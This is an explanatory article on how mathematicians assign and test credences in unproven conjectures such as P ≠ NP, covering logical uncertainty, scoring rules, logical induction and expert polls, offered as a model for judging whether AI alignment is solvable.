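# Mathematicians' credences in unproven conjectures as a model for belief about whether AI alignment is solvable

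## Belief about a mathematical claim nobody has proved

A conjecture is a precisely stated mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians still hold beliefs about conjectures, often strong ones. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, the best-known open claim in computer science, and a few state their confidence as a percentage. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) hold similar beliefs about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend. Some think the problem has a solution, others suspect it has none, and neither side has a proof. Mathematics has a much longer record of such beliefs, including many that later turned out right or wrong, so it is a reasonable place to look for a model of how to form them.

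### Proof, evidence and credence

A proof is a chain of steps that starts from accepted axioms and follows accepted rules, so anyone who accepts the axioms and rules must accept the conclusion. Published proofs usually skip the smallest steps but give experts enough detail to fill them in. Computers now check every step of the proofs for a growing number of results, often in Lean, a programming language used for this purpose.

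Evidence is anything short of a proof that bears on whether a claim is true. One example is the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes (1984 = 1979 + 5, for example). The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, reported that computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. But almost all even numbers are larger than that, and no amount of checking can cover them all. Patterns in numbers sometimes break late. Gowers's example is e raised to the power π√163, which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925… Someone who worked it out to twelve decimal places would see only nines after the point and would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it is a whole number.

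A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to Gowers, mathematicians mostly say "probably" or "almost certainly" and would convert these into betting odds only if pressed. Their confidence varies a good deal between conjectures. In 2023 he wrote that his colleagues were extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and slightly less confident of P ≠ NP. He gave the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, "at least a 90% chance".

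Bernhard Riemann called his own hypothesis "very probable" in 1859 and put the search for a proof aside after a few failed attempts (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, 167 years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof written in Lean, which he had developed with Anthropic's AI model Claude. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that the communities who maintain Lean and its library verified it the next day.

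Mathematicians have a practical reason to form such beliefs before the proof arrives. Research problems can eat years, and anyone choosing what to work on has to guess which statements are true and which have proofs within reach. The guessing continues inside each problem. To show that P implies Q, a mathematician looks for some intermediate statement R, and there may be several candidates to choose between. Early in his career Gowers spent a long time trying to prove a theorem that would have solved a famous problem, and somebody later found a counterexample to it. (He got useful ideas out of the attempt, so he does not count the time as wasted.)

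### P versus NP

The conjecture discussed most often here concerns P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answers to a problem can always quickly find them too.

Sudoku shows the difference between checking a solution and finding one. You can check a completed grid by looking for repeats in each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, which makes 27 short checks. If a puzzle gives 30 of the 81 numbers, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill the remaining cells, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer can solve an ordinary sudoku in a fraction of a second without trying them all, so Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* states the problem for grids of any size. A computer can still quickly check a 100 × 100 grid, which takes 300 checks of 100 cells each. But nobody knows a method of solving that stays quick on every puzzle as the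 grids grow.

An algorithm counts as quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. At n = 300, n² is 90,000, whereas 2³⁰⁰, the number of cases in a typical brute-force search of that size, is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of those where every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate, such as a completed grid, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Every problem in P is also in NP, because solving a problem is one way to check an answer. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) sets out this question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize.

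Stephen Cook showed in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently, that some problems in NP are as hard as any problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of these "NP-complete" problems would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, which would prove that P equals NP. Researchers have since identified thousands of NP-complete problems, including sudoku on grids of any size, colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network.

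If P = NP, fast methods exist for all of these problems. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and passwords would fail in principle, because it relies on problems that are hard to solve without a secret key. Cook points out that the effects on mathematics would be just as large: since checking a formal proof takes polynomial time, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. In practice, these effects depend on the algorithm being usable, which the definition does not guarantee. A program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but could not finish even at n = 10. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), saying that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable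 in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

If P ≠ NP, then no algorithm, whoever or whatever designs it, solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. This guarantee concerns only the worst cases. Cook notes that a fast algorithm could still work on "most" inputs, which might be enough to make cryptography impossible.

As of 3 December 2026, nobody had proved either P = NP or P ≠ NP. That day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Eight days earlier, his fellow theorist Scott Aaronson had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. The two agree about the claim but disagree sharply about when anyone will prove it,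 which shows that a credence in a conjecture is different from a forecast of its proof.

### Why "97%" is a puzzle

On 24 November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. It had been 97% until one recent result in the field led him to cut it to 95%, and another had just raised it by a point. Taken literally, this breaks the rules of probability, though most readers will find it a sensible way to talk.

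Chance plays no part in whether P equals NP. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem either exists or does not, and Aaronson wrote in the comments under *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP* that this would remain so even if the accepted axioms of mathematics contradicted each other. Under the rules of standard probability theory, anything logically certain has probability 1, and anything that follows from a statement is at least as probable as that statement. Suppose that someone is sure of the axioms, and that P ≠ NP follows from them by a thousand-page proof that nobody has found. By the second rule, this person must already give P ≠ NP a probability of 1. If the axioms imply P = NP instead, the required probability is 0. The rules allow a number in between only if the axioms settle the question neither way, and a mathematician's doubt is not usually about that. So 97% looks like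 a mistake whichever answer is right, and only solving the problem would correct it.

Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, a name due to Jaakko Hintikka. Most formal accounts of knowledge assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to show how far this assumption is from real people. You can probably check in your head whether 43 × 37 = 1591, but you probably can't find the prime factors of 1591 that way, although the answer is the same fact. The example concerns knowledge, but credences have the same problem, because the rules of probability also require a person to have already drawn every logical consequence. Real people have what is usually called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim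 whose truth is already fixed by logic but which nobody has worked out.

Gowers compares a conjecture to a tossed coin hidden under your hand. The coin has already landed heads or tails, but it still makes sense for someone else to say that the probability of heads is 1/2. This answers the simple objection that something already settled cannot have a probability, but the two cases differ in other ways. Everything the onlooker knows is consistent with either heads or tails, whereas one of the two answers to P versus NP contradicts facts of logic and arithmetic. You can also toss a coin many times and count the heads, while a conjecture is a single fixed statement.

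Gowers has a better example for the second difficulty. About 7% of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. He picked one of them by a fixed rule, taking five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and adding them to 1,000,000, and before doing the calculation he gave the result a 7% chance of being prime. There was no randomness in this, and the answer was fixed before he began. The 7% still made sense because he could have used any number of similar rules, and about 7% of them would have led to a prime. (His number was 1,006,441, which happens to be prime. An event with a 7% chance does occur now and then.)

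For a famous conjecture, it is much less clear which other statements belong in the comparison. Gowers thinks that mathematicians treat such a conjecture as one of a class of similar claims, and that their credence reflects how claims in that class tend to turn out. This seems right as a description, but it makes the credence depend on which class a person chooses, which in turn depends on what they know. Someone who regards e^(π√163) as an arbitrary expression should think it very unlikely to fall within a million-millionth of a whole number, while a number theorist who knows that 163 has special properties should be less sure. Some researchers have also tried to replace the rules of probability with ones that a reasoner with limited computing power could follow. The best-known result is a theory called logical induction.

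### Odds and Bayes factors

Mathematicians change their credences as evidence comes in, and the changes are easiest to follow as odds. The odds on a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and 97% means roughly 32 to 1.

The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, multiply the odds by it. Suppose that a conjecture implies some further statement, which would have only a one-in-five chance of being true if the conjecture were false, and that somebody then proves the further statement. The Bayes factor is 1 divided by 1/5, which is 5:

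The odds start at 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. Multiplying them by 5 raises them to 20 to 1, a credence of about 95%.

The same evidence moves a confident person by fewer percentage points. Someone who starts at 97% ends at about 99.4%. A Bayes factor below 1 lowers the odds, and a factor near 1 barely changes them, which happens when the evidence was likely even if the claim were false. Gowers gives the example of learning that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture implies this, but primes are common enough that it would very probably be true even if the conjecture failed for some other number, so learning it barely supports the conjecture. Multiplying the factors for two pieces of evidence can count the same information twice, because the second may largely repeat the first.

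In mathematics, the hard part of the calculation is estimating how probable the evidence would be if the conjecture were false. If the conjecture is in fact true, its falsehood is logically impossible, so the estimate raises the puzzle about logical omniscience again. Mathematicians make the estimate anyway, usually without numbers, and Gowers calls their reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" for that reason.

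### Why compare this with alignment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. That case worries people most, because developers may be unable to judge the system's work. In-principle solvability is the claim that some method of alignment exists, whether or not anyone finds it in time. A person could believe this and still expect disaster if they thought the method would take fifty years to find and dangerous systems would arrive in five.

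"P = NP" asserts that a certain kind of algorithm exists, and "alignment is solvable in principle" similarly asserts that a certain kind of method exists. One working example, with a demonstration that it works, would prove either claim. Disproving either one requires ruling out every candidate, including those nobody has thought of. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves the problem of finding large groups of mutual friends. In both cases, people have to form a view without a working example or an impossibility proof.

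Chris Olah of Anthropic used "P vs NP" to label one level on a chart of how difficult alignment might be. The label describes only a degree of difficulty. Most experts think no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but that is not evidence that no method of alignment exists. The way those experts reach and revise their credences might carry over to alignment, but even that is uncertain, because P versus NP has a short, exact statement and nobody has yet written one for alignment that the field accepts.

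## What it takes for such beliefs to be calibrated

Copying the experts' methods makes sense only if their credences are reliable, and a single credence is nearly impossible to check. Someone who held a conjecture at 97% hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it turns out false, because about three in a hundred such claims should fail. Any check therefore has to cover many claims. A person is calibrated if about 90% of the claims they hold at 90% turn out true, about 60% of the claims they hold at 60%, and so on.

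### Scoring a credence

A scoring rule turns a credence and an outcome into a penalty. The two best-known rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, date from 1950 (Brier) and 1952 (Good), according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The Brier score is the squared distance between the credence and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. For a claim held at credence q, the penalty is therefore (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the credence given to the actual outcome, so the penalty is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false.

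| Credence | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 97% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

When Alpöge's Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, someone who had given it a 97% chance of being true received a penalty of 0.0009 under the Brier score, or 0.03 under the logarithmic score. A refutation would have made the penalty 0.94 or 3.51. Someone at 90%, the lowest figure Gowers would accept, received a penalty of 0.01 or 0.11, so the more confident person did only slightly better.

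Under both rules, a person who believes a claim to degree p gets the best expected score only by stating p. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls such rules "strictly proper". With the Brier score, a person who believes p but states x expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest when x equals p. By contrast, scoring people only on whether they were on the right side of 50% gives them no reason to distinguish 60% from 97%.

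The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules behave very differently near certainty. If you believe a claim at 97% and round it up to 100%, your expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.0291 to 0.0300, but your expected logarithmic penalty becomes infinite, because the penalty for a false claim held at 100% is infinite. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that Selten criticised the logarithmic score in 1998 for having no upper limit. For famous conjectures, which people often hold at 95% or more, this seems as much a strength as a weakness, since the Brier score barely distinguishes 99% from 99.99%.

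A good score takes more than calibration. Suppose that 80 out of 100 conjectures turn out true. Someone who gave every conjecture 80% is perfectly calibrated but has not picked out the doubtful ones. Someone who gave 95% to 80 conjectures, of which 76 were true, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 were true, is also perfectly calibrated, but has an average Brier penalty of 0.07 instead of 0.16. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes how any proper score splits into a calibration loss and a "refinement loss", which is the loss from giving the same probability to claims that turn out differently.

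### How many resolved conjectures it takes

If a perfectly calibrated person holds 20 independent claims at 95%, on average one will turn out false. There is a 36% chance that none will, and about a 7.5% chance that three or more will. Three false claims would therefore be some reason to suspect overconfidence, but far from proof. A good record doesn't prove much either, because an overconfident person whose "95%" claims are true only 85% of the time still has a 40% chance of getting two or fewer wrong out of 20.

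Telling a 90% believer from a 97% believer takes much longer. Suppose two mathematicians state credences for the same independent conjectures, one always 90% and the other always 97%. Each conjecture that turns out true gives a Bayes factor of 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, in favour of the 97% believer. Each one that turns out false gives a factor of 0.10/0.03, or about 3.3, in favour of the 90% believer, so one refutation cancels about 16 proofs. Comparing their logarithmic scores gives the same answer, because the scores for independent claims add up. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the total is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to the whole set of outcomes.

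Starting from even odds, 40 proofs in a row would bring the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the 97% believer over the 90% believer. But even if 97% is the right rate, a run of 40 without a refutation has only a 30% chance. Allowing for occasional refutations, it takes about 80 resolved conjectures on average to reach 20 to 1. A test with a fixed cutoff needs more. With 130 resolved conjectures, one could side with the 97% believer if at most seven are false and with the 90% believer otherwise. This rule would be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever believer is right. Few mathematicians can have a record that long, because they rarely put numbers on their beliefs. Scoring published lists of expert predictions against outcomes supplies more cases, but it tests the group rather than any one member.

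All of this assumes that the conjectures are independent, and they usually aren't. In an extreme case, someone is 97% confident in each of a thousand claims of the form "no polynomial-time algorithm solves this NP-complete problem". These claims are all true if P ≠ NP and all false otherwise, so the person will be right about all of them or none, and their record will carry only as much information as a single claim.

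Weaker links between outcomes also make a person's success rate much harder to estimate. If every pair of outcomes on a list has a correlation of just 0.1, 130 claims pin down that rate no better than about nine independent claims would, and even an infinite list would be worth only ten. A correlation of 0.1 doesn't seem high for conjectures in one field, since they often rest on the same picture of how primes or algorithms behave. If that picture is wrong, a sensible person can be wrong about many of them at once.

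### Logical induction

With records this short, a theory of what a good reasoner's credences look like would help. The standard rules of probability cannot provide one because they require logical omniscience. Philosophers have tried to relax these rules. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person has to respect an implication only once they know of it, and Haim Gaifman also weakened the rules in 2004 for reasoners with limited resources.

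Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that relaxing the rules does not settle what credence a claim should get before anyone has found the proof. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They wanted a principled way to decide how much to raise it.

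Their proposal treats credences as market prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 97 cents stands for a credence of 97%. The reasoner posts prices every day, while a slow theorem-prover publishes more and more theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of basic arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's job is to price sentences accurately before the prover reaches them.

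A trader is a computer program for profiting from bad prices. It takes in the day's number and all the prices so far, then places orders to buy and sell. Its running time can grow only polynomially with the number of days. Its holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that the published theorems do not yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across all these labellings and all days, stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader can exploit the market.

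Suppose that a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, every share is worth a dollar. The trader then gains 50 cents a day and has risked only what it spent before publication, so this market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If a share in a sentence and a share in its negation together cost 80 cents, buying both yields a sure profit of 20 cents.

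(Valuing shares in this way has another purpose. A market that paid out only when a proof appeared would be pricing provability and not truth, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains.)

A classic argument for the rules of probability says that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A bookmaker who knows a logical fact that you don't can offer you such bets, so only a logically omniscient person would be safe. The criterion from Garrabrant and colleagues weakens this requirement by asking for safety only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

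They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion:

1. It goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, taking in one more each day, and gives each of them budgets that it cannot overspend.
2. It merges their orders into those of one large trader, in which the traders further down the list count for less.
3. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, however the sentences turn out.

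Such prices always exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. If a trader buys a share at one price and sells it at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. With many sentences at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The algorithm finds the prices by brute force. Since the daily gains cannot add up to more than a dollar, the combined trader does not exploit the market. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

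This criterion implies that the price of every provable sentence tends to $1 and that of every refutable sentence tends to $0. If a fast program can generate an endless series of theorems, from some point on the price of the nth theorem is close to $1 by day n, even if its proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

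When no efficient method finds a pattern, the price is based on how often similar claims are true, so the claim that a very late digit of π is a 7 trades at about 10 cents. Gowers reasoned similarly when he gave his number a 7% chance of being prime. But he had to choose the comparison class himself, whereas in this market any trader who finds a better class can profit from it until prices reflect it.

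The calibration guarantee applies to infinite sequences of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or refute. If the market prices infinitely many of these sentences between 79 and 81 cents when their turn comes, and the fraction of those that are true settles to a limit, that limit lies between 79% and 81%. If the fraction never settles, it still keeps returning to that range, or as close to it as you like.

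In between, the market's prices can seem badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in growing clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true if some unpredictable digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a huge cluster comes up true, almost everything the market priced at 50 cents will have been true. They can rule out lasting bias if there is time to work out how earlier sentences turned out before the market prices the next one. Mathematicians don't get that kind of feedback from famous conjectures, because a conjecture can stay open for longer than a career.

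The logical induction criterion does not determine what credence P ≠ NP should have today, because it concerns only the long run. A market that meets it still meets it after someone changes all of its prices on a finite number of days. In the paper's example, the market prices every sentence at zero on day 23. A price of 3 cents for P ≠ NP today is therefore as permissible as 97 cents. Waiting a fixed time does not solve the problem either, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute how long the price of a theorem will take to come within a given distance of $1. They write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

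MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, builds a different model from logical induction for fair bets on unproved statements, which also has a version with computationally limited traders, and comments that putting probabilities on "semi-rigorous" proofs would be inherently subjective. Logical induction also doesn't cover how to act or which question to think about next. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, address decisions with a related theory, in which an agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those whose predicted rewards it receives. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still describes logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, ten years after it appeared. Logical induction makes precise what good mathematical guessing could mean, but it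 doesn't provide a number for someone choosing between 90% and 97%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

One correction does work for a single claim. Some arguments for a conjecture yield a probability extremely close to 1, but that figure assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about estimates of catastrophic risk. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the rules of probability give:

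P(claim) = P(claim | A) × P(A) + P(claim | not A) × P(not A)

The last line of reasoning needs a fallback, which is the credence you would have in the claim if you learned that the argument was unsound. Suppose an argument gives the claim a probability of 99.9%, the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and your fallback is 60%. Your credence should then be 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05, or about 98%. This raises the chance that the claim is false from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 48. Strengthening the argument barely changes the result, which would still be 98% if the argument gave 100%. Raising the fallback to 90% has a larger effect, bringing the result to 99.4%.

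Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. They admit their own paper could be flawed too, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should raise their estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

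The rate at which arguments fail is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny of the top journals. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. They suggest looking separately at the theory, the model built from it and the calculations. A heuristic argument for a conjecture can fail in similar places, for example by treating quantities as independent when they are not. None of the published rates come from heuristic arguments, so the 5% above is a guess.

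Long arguments need particular care because small chances of error at each step add up. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year, using a chain of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the chain would be about 0.3%. Physicists found a flaw in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster there, a figure so small that nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken.

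A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%, which would raise the 98% in the example to about 99.8%. The second argument could add almost nothing if both rest on the same assumption about how primes behave.

The correction applies to the number an argument yields. Aaronson's 96% for P ≠ NP is an overall credence, which should already include his doubts about the arguments behind it, so discounting it would count those doubts twice.

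## What polls and bets of experts measure

Aaronson is unusual in publishing an overall credence in P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams has published percentages for a list of such claims. For most experts, the only public record is which side they took when asked. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled them three times and published the answers in 2002, 2012 and 2019.

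### Gasarch's three polls

For the first poll, as Gasarch explained in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), he posted his questions to newsgroups for theorists and emailed theorists whose addresses he happened to have. He asked when someone would resolve the problem, which way it would go and what techniques it would take. People replied in their own words, and exactly 100 did. For the second poll he emailed more than 200 theorists and appealed for answers on a blog, in *I am conducting a NEW POLL on P vs NP* (Gasarch, 2011), and 152 people replied. The third used an online form from SurveyMonkey, which any blog reader could fill in, and 124 people did. Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, set the three results side by side:

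| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Neither | P ≠ NP, share of all replies | P ≠ NP, share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

Support for P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88% because respondents who took neither side disappeared. Those who took a side split in much the same way each time, as the last column shows. The 2019 form offered only "yes" and "no", which may be why the last of the undecided disappeared. Gasarch also wondered whether the field had matured, which could explain why their share had already fallen between 2002 and 2012, when people could still write any answer.

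Two other figures in circulation need correcting. Gasarch's blog post *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019) puts support for P ≠ NP at "about 80%", and Lipton and Regan (2020) repeated that figure in *Our Thoughts on P=NP*, but 109 out of 124 is 88%. In 2002, only four people thought the question was independent of the axioms, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that P = NP. The figure of eight that sometimes appears also counts one person who said the answer would depend on the model and three who said the question was *not* independent of one particular axiom system.

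Gasarch also reported that 99% of "the experts" said P ≠ NP in 2019, against 87% of everyone else. By experts he meant respondents who had thought seriously about the problem, and his blog post says that this was his own judgment. He gave percentages for the group but no headcount. One can nearly work it out, though. On whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring whole numbers, the experts split 31% yes, 62% no and 7% don't know, which fits 4, 8 and 1 out of 13. Removing 13 such people from the full results also reproduces most of the percentages he gave for the rest. No split of 13 people comes out at 99%, so the figure is probably a loose way of writing "all of them". (On another question the paper has 98% of the experts agreeing, while the blog post has all of them.)

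If that is right, the 99% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if one in ten serious researchers believed P = NP, a random group of 13 would all reject it about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on who is in the group, since elsewhere in the same paper Gasarch names Moshe Vardi, Donald Knuth, Richard Lipton and Emanuele Viola as serious people who think P = NP.

### Why a headcount is not a credence

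Someone who ticks "P ≠ NP" presumably gives it a credence above 50%, but the tick doesn't show how far above. The 109 people who ticked it in 2019 might all have been 99% sure, or all 60% sure. If they had all been at 51% and the 15 dissenters at 1%, the average credence in P ≠ NP would have been 45%, despite the 88% majority.

The comments suggest that confidence varied a lot. Fortnow compared people who believe P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive. Dmytro Taranovsky voted the same way as Fortnow but wrote of "substantial uncertainty", because "we fundamentally do not understand computation". Aaronson answered the second poll in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, comparing his confidence in P ≠ NP to his confidence that a 500-foot marmoset from Venus would not devour him the next day. Taken literally, that implies far more confidence than the 96% he gave, after some revisions,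 in November 2026. Some surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem by asking for a probability.

One question in the 2019 poll came closer to measuring strength of belief. Gasarch asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent complexity theorists telling them that someone had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 72 would still guess P ≠ NP and 17 would switch to P = NP. Someone who believes P ≠ NP could reasonably switch if they think a proof is far off but a clever algorithm showing P = NP could be found at any time. Gasarch wrote in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2019) that he would switch too.

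Someone 97% confident that P ≠ NP has odds of about 32 to 1, so to switch to P = NP they must think a solution was at least 32 times as likely to arrive that night if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. For someone at 60%, a Bayes factor of 1.5 is enough. The answer therefore reflects both how likely someone thinks P ≠ NP is and how close they think a proof is. It also depends on who brings the news. Fortnow said he would guess P ≠ NP because the three messengers were complexity theorists, and that three experts on algorithms "might be a different story".

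### How much evidence a majority provides

Suppose that all 124 respondents formed their views independently, and that each had a 60% chance of being right. Each vote for P ≠ NP would then carry a Bayes factor of 1.5, and each vote for P = NP would cancel one vote for P ≠ NP. A margin of 94 votes would give a factor of 1.5⁹⁴, or more than 10¹⁶. Nobody thinks a poll can make P ≠ NP that certain, and the calculation's main flaw is the assumption of independence.

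Experts on P versus NP mostly rely on the same evidence. Richard Karp, who did much of the early work on NP-completeness, wrote in the 2002 poll that his only argument for believing P ≠ NP was the failure of all efforts to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Everyone in the field knows about those failures, so a hundred experts who cite them are all giving the same reason. Their agreement is still some evidence that the reason looks good to people who understand it.

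Experts also influence each other. Students usually learn P ≠ NP as a working assumption, long before they can judge it. Taranovsky thanked Gasarch for the survey because, without proofs, "the best we have are the opinions of experts". Anyone who relies on those opinions will tend to vote with the majority they have read about. Wikipedia links to the 2002 poll, so some later respondents probably knew how their colleagues had voted.

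The respondents were also self-selected. Of the 94 people who stated their highest degree in 2019, 65% had a PhD, and the answers suggest that some of the others were guessing. Two respondents who said P = NP also said that satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, has no polynomial-sized circuits, which contradicts P = NP. In 2012, only 13 people commented on whether allowing an algorithm to flip coins enlarges the class of problems it can solve quickly, and all 13 said it does not. In 2019, when everyone was asked, 33 out of 94 said it does. Gasarch suspected that more non-experts were answering.

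Other groups give very different results. In Slashdot's *P=NP*, an undated poll on a technology news site, 23% of 40,909 votes were for "false", 12% were for "true" and another 23% were for "undecidable". The site warns against using these numbers for anything important. People who claim to have settled the question lean towards P = NP, unlike the experts. Lipton and Regan counted 116 such claims on a list last updated in 2016, of which 62 were for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. They suggest that it is easier to imagine having found one algorithm that works than having ruled out every algorithm.

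Gasarch's respondents seem the best of these groups to listen to, but a whole field can share a bad intuition. Lipton and Regan (2011), in *Polls And Predictions And P=NP*, illustrate this with a made-up poll set at a 1983 conference. The imaginary respondents consider whether a reasonably short program could tell if most of its input bits are 1s while keeping track of only a fixed number of possible states as it reads them. Such a program seems to have nowhere to store the count, and 61 of the 70 who give a definite answer say no, the same split as in Gasarch's first poll. David Barrington later proved that such programs exist. Lipton thinks the invented poll reflects what people believed at the time and says Barrington's result was "a huge surprise".

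### The dissenters' reasons

Some votes for P = NP did not express sincere beliefs. A few of the nine people who gave that answer in the 2002 poll said they did it just to be contrary. Vardi, who had put "nontrivial odds" on P = NP when a colleague collected informal bets, called this a "protest vote" against everyone else's confidence and said he had no deep intuition that the two classes are equal. The main argument for P ≠ NP is that nobody has found a fundamentally better method than exhaustive search. He thought this argument was weak because people have only begun to explore the space of possible algorithms.

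The computer scientist Donald Knuth believes that P = NP, and he gave his reasons in 2014 in InformIT's *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth*. He thinks there is some number M, perhaps unimaginably large, and an algorithm that solves every NP problem of size n in n^M steps. One of his reasons, which he calls naive, is that if P ≠ NP, it is hard to believe that so many brilliant people have failed to discover why. Another is that so many algorithms run in n^M steps when M is enormous that he finds it hard to believe all of them fail.

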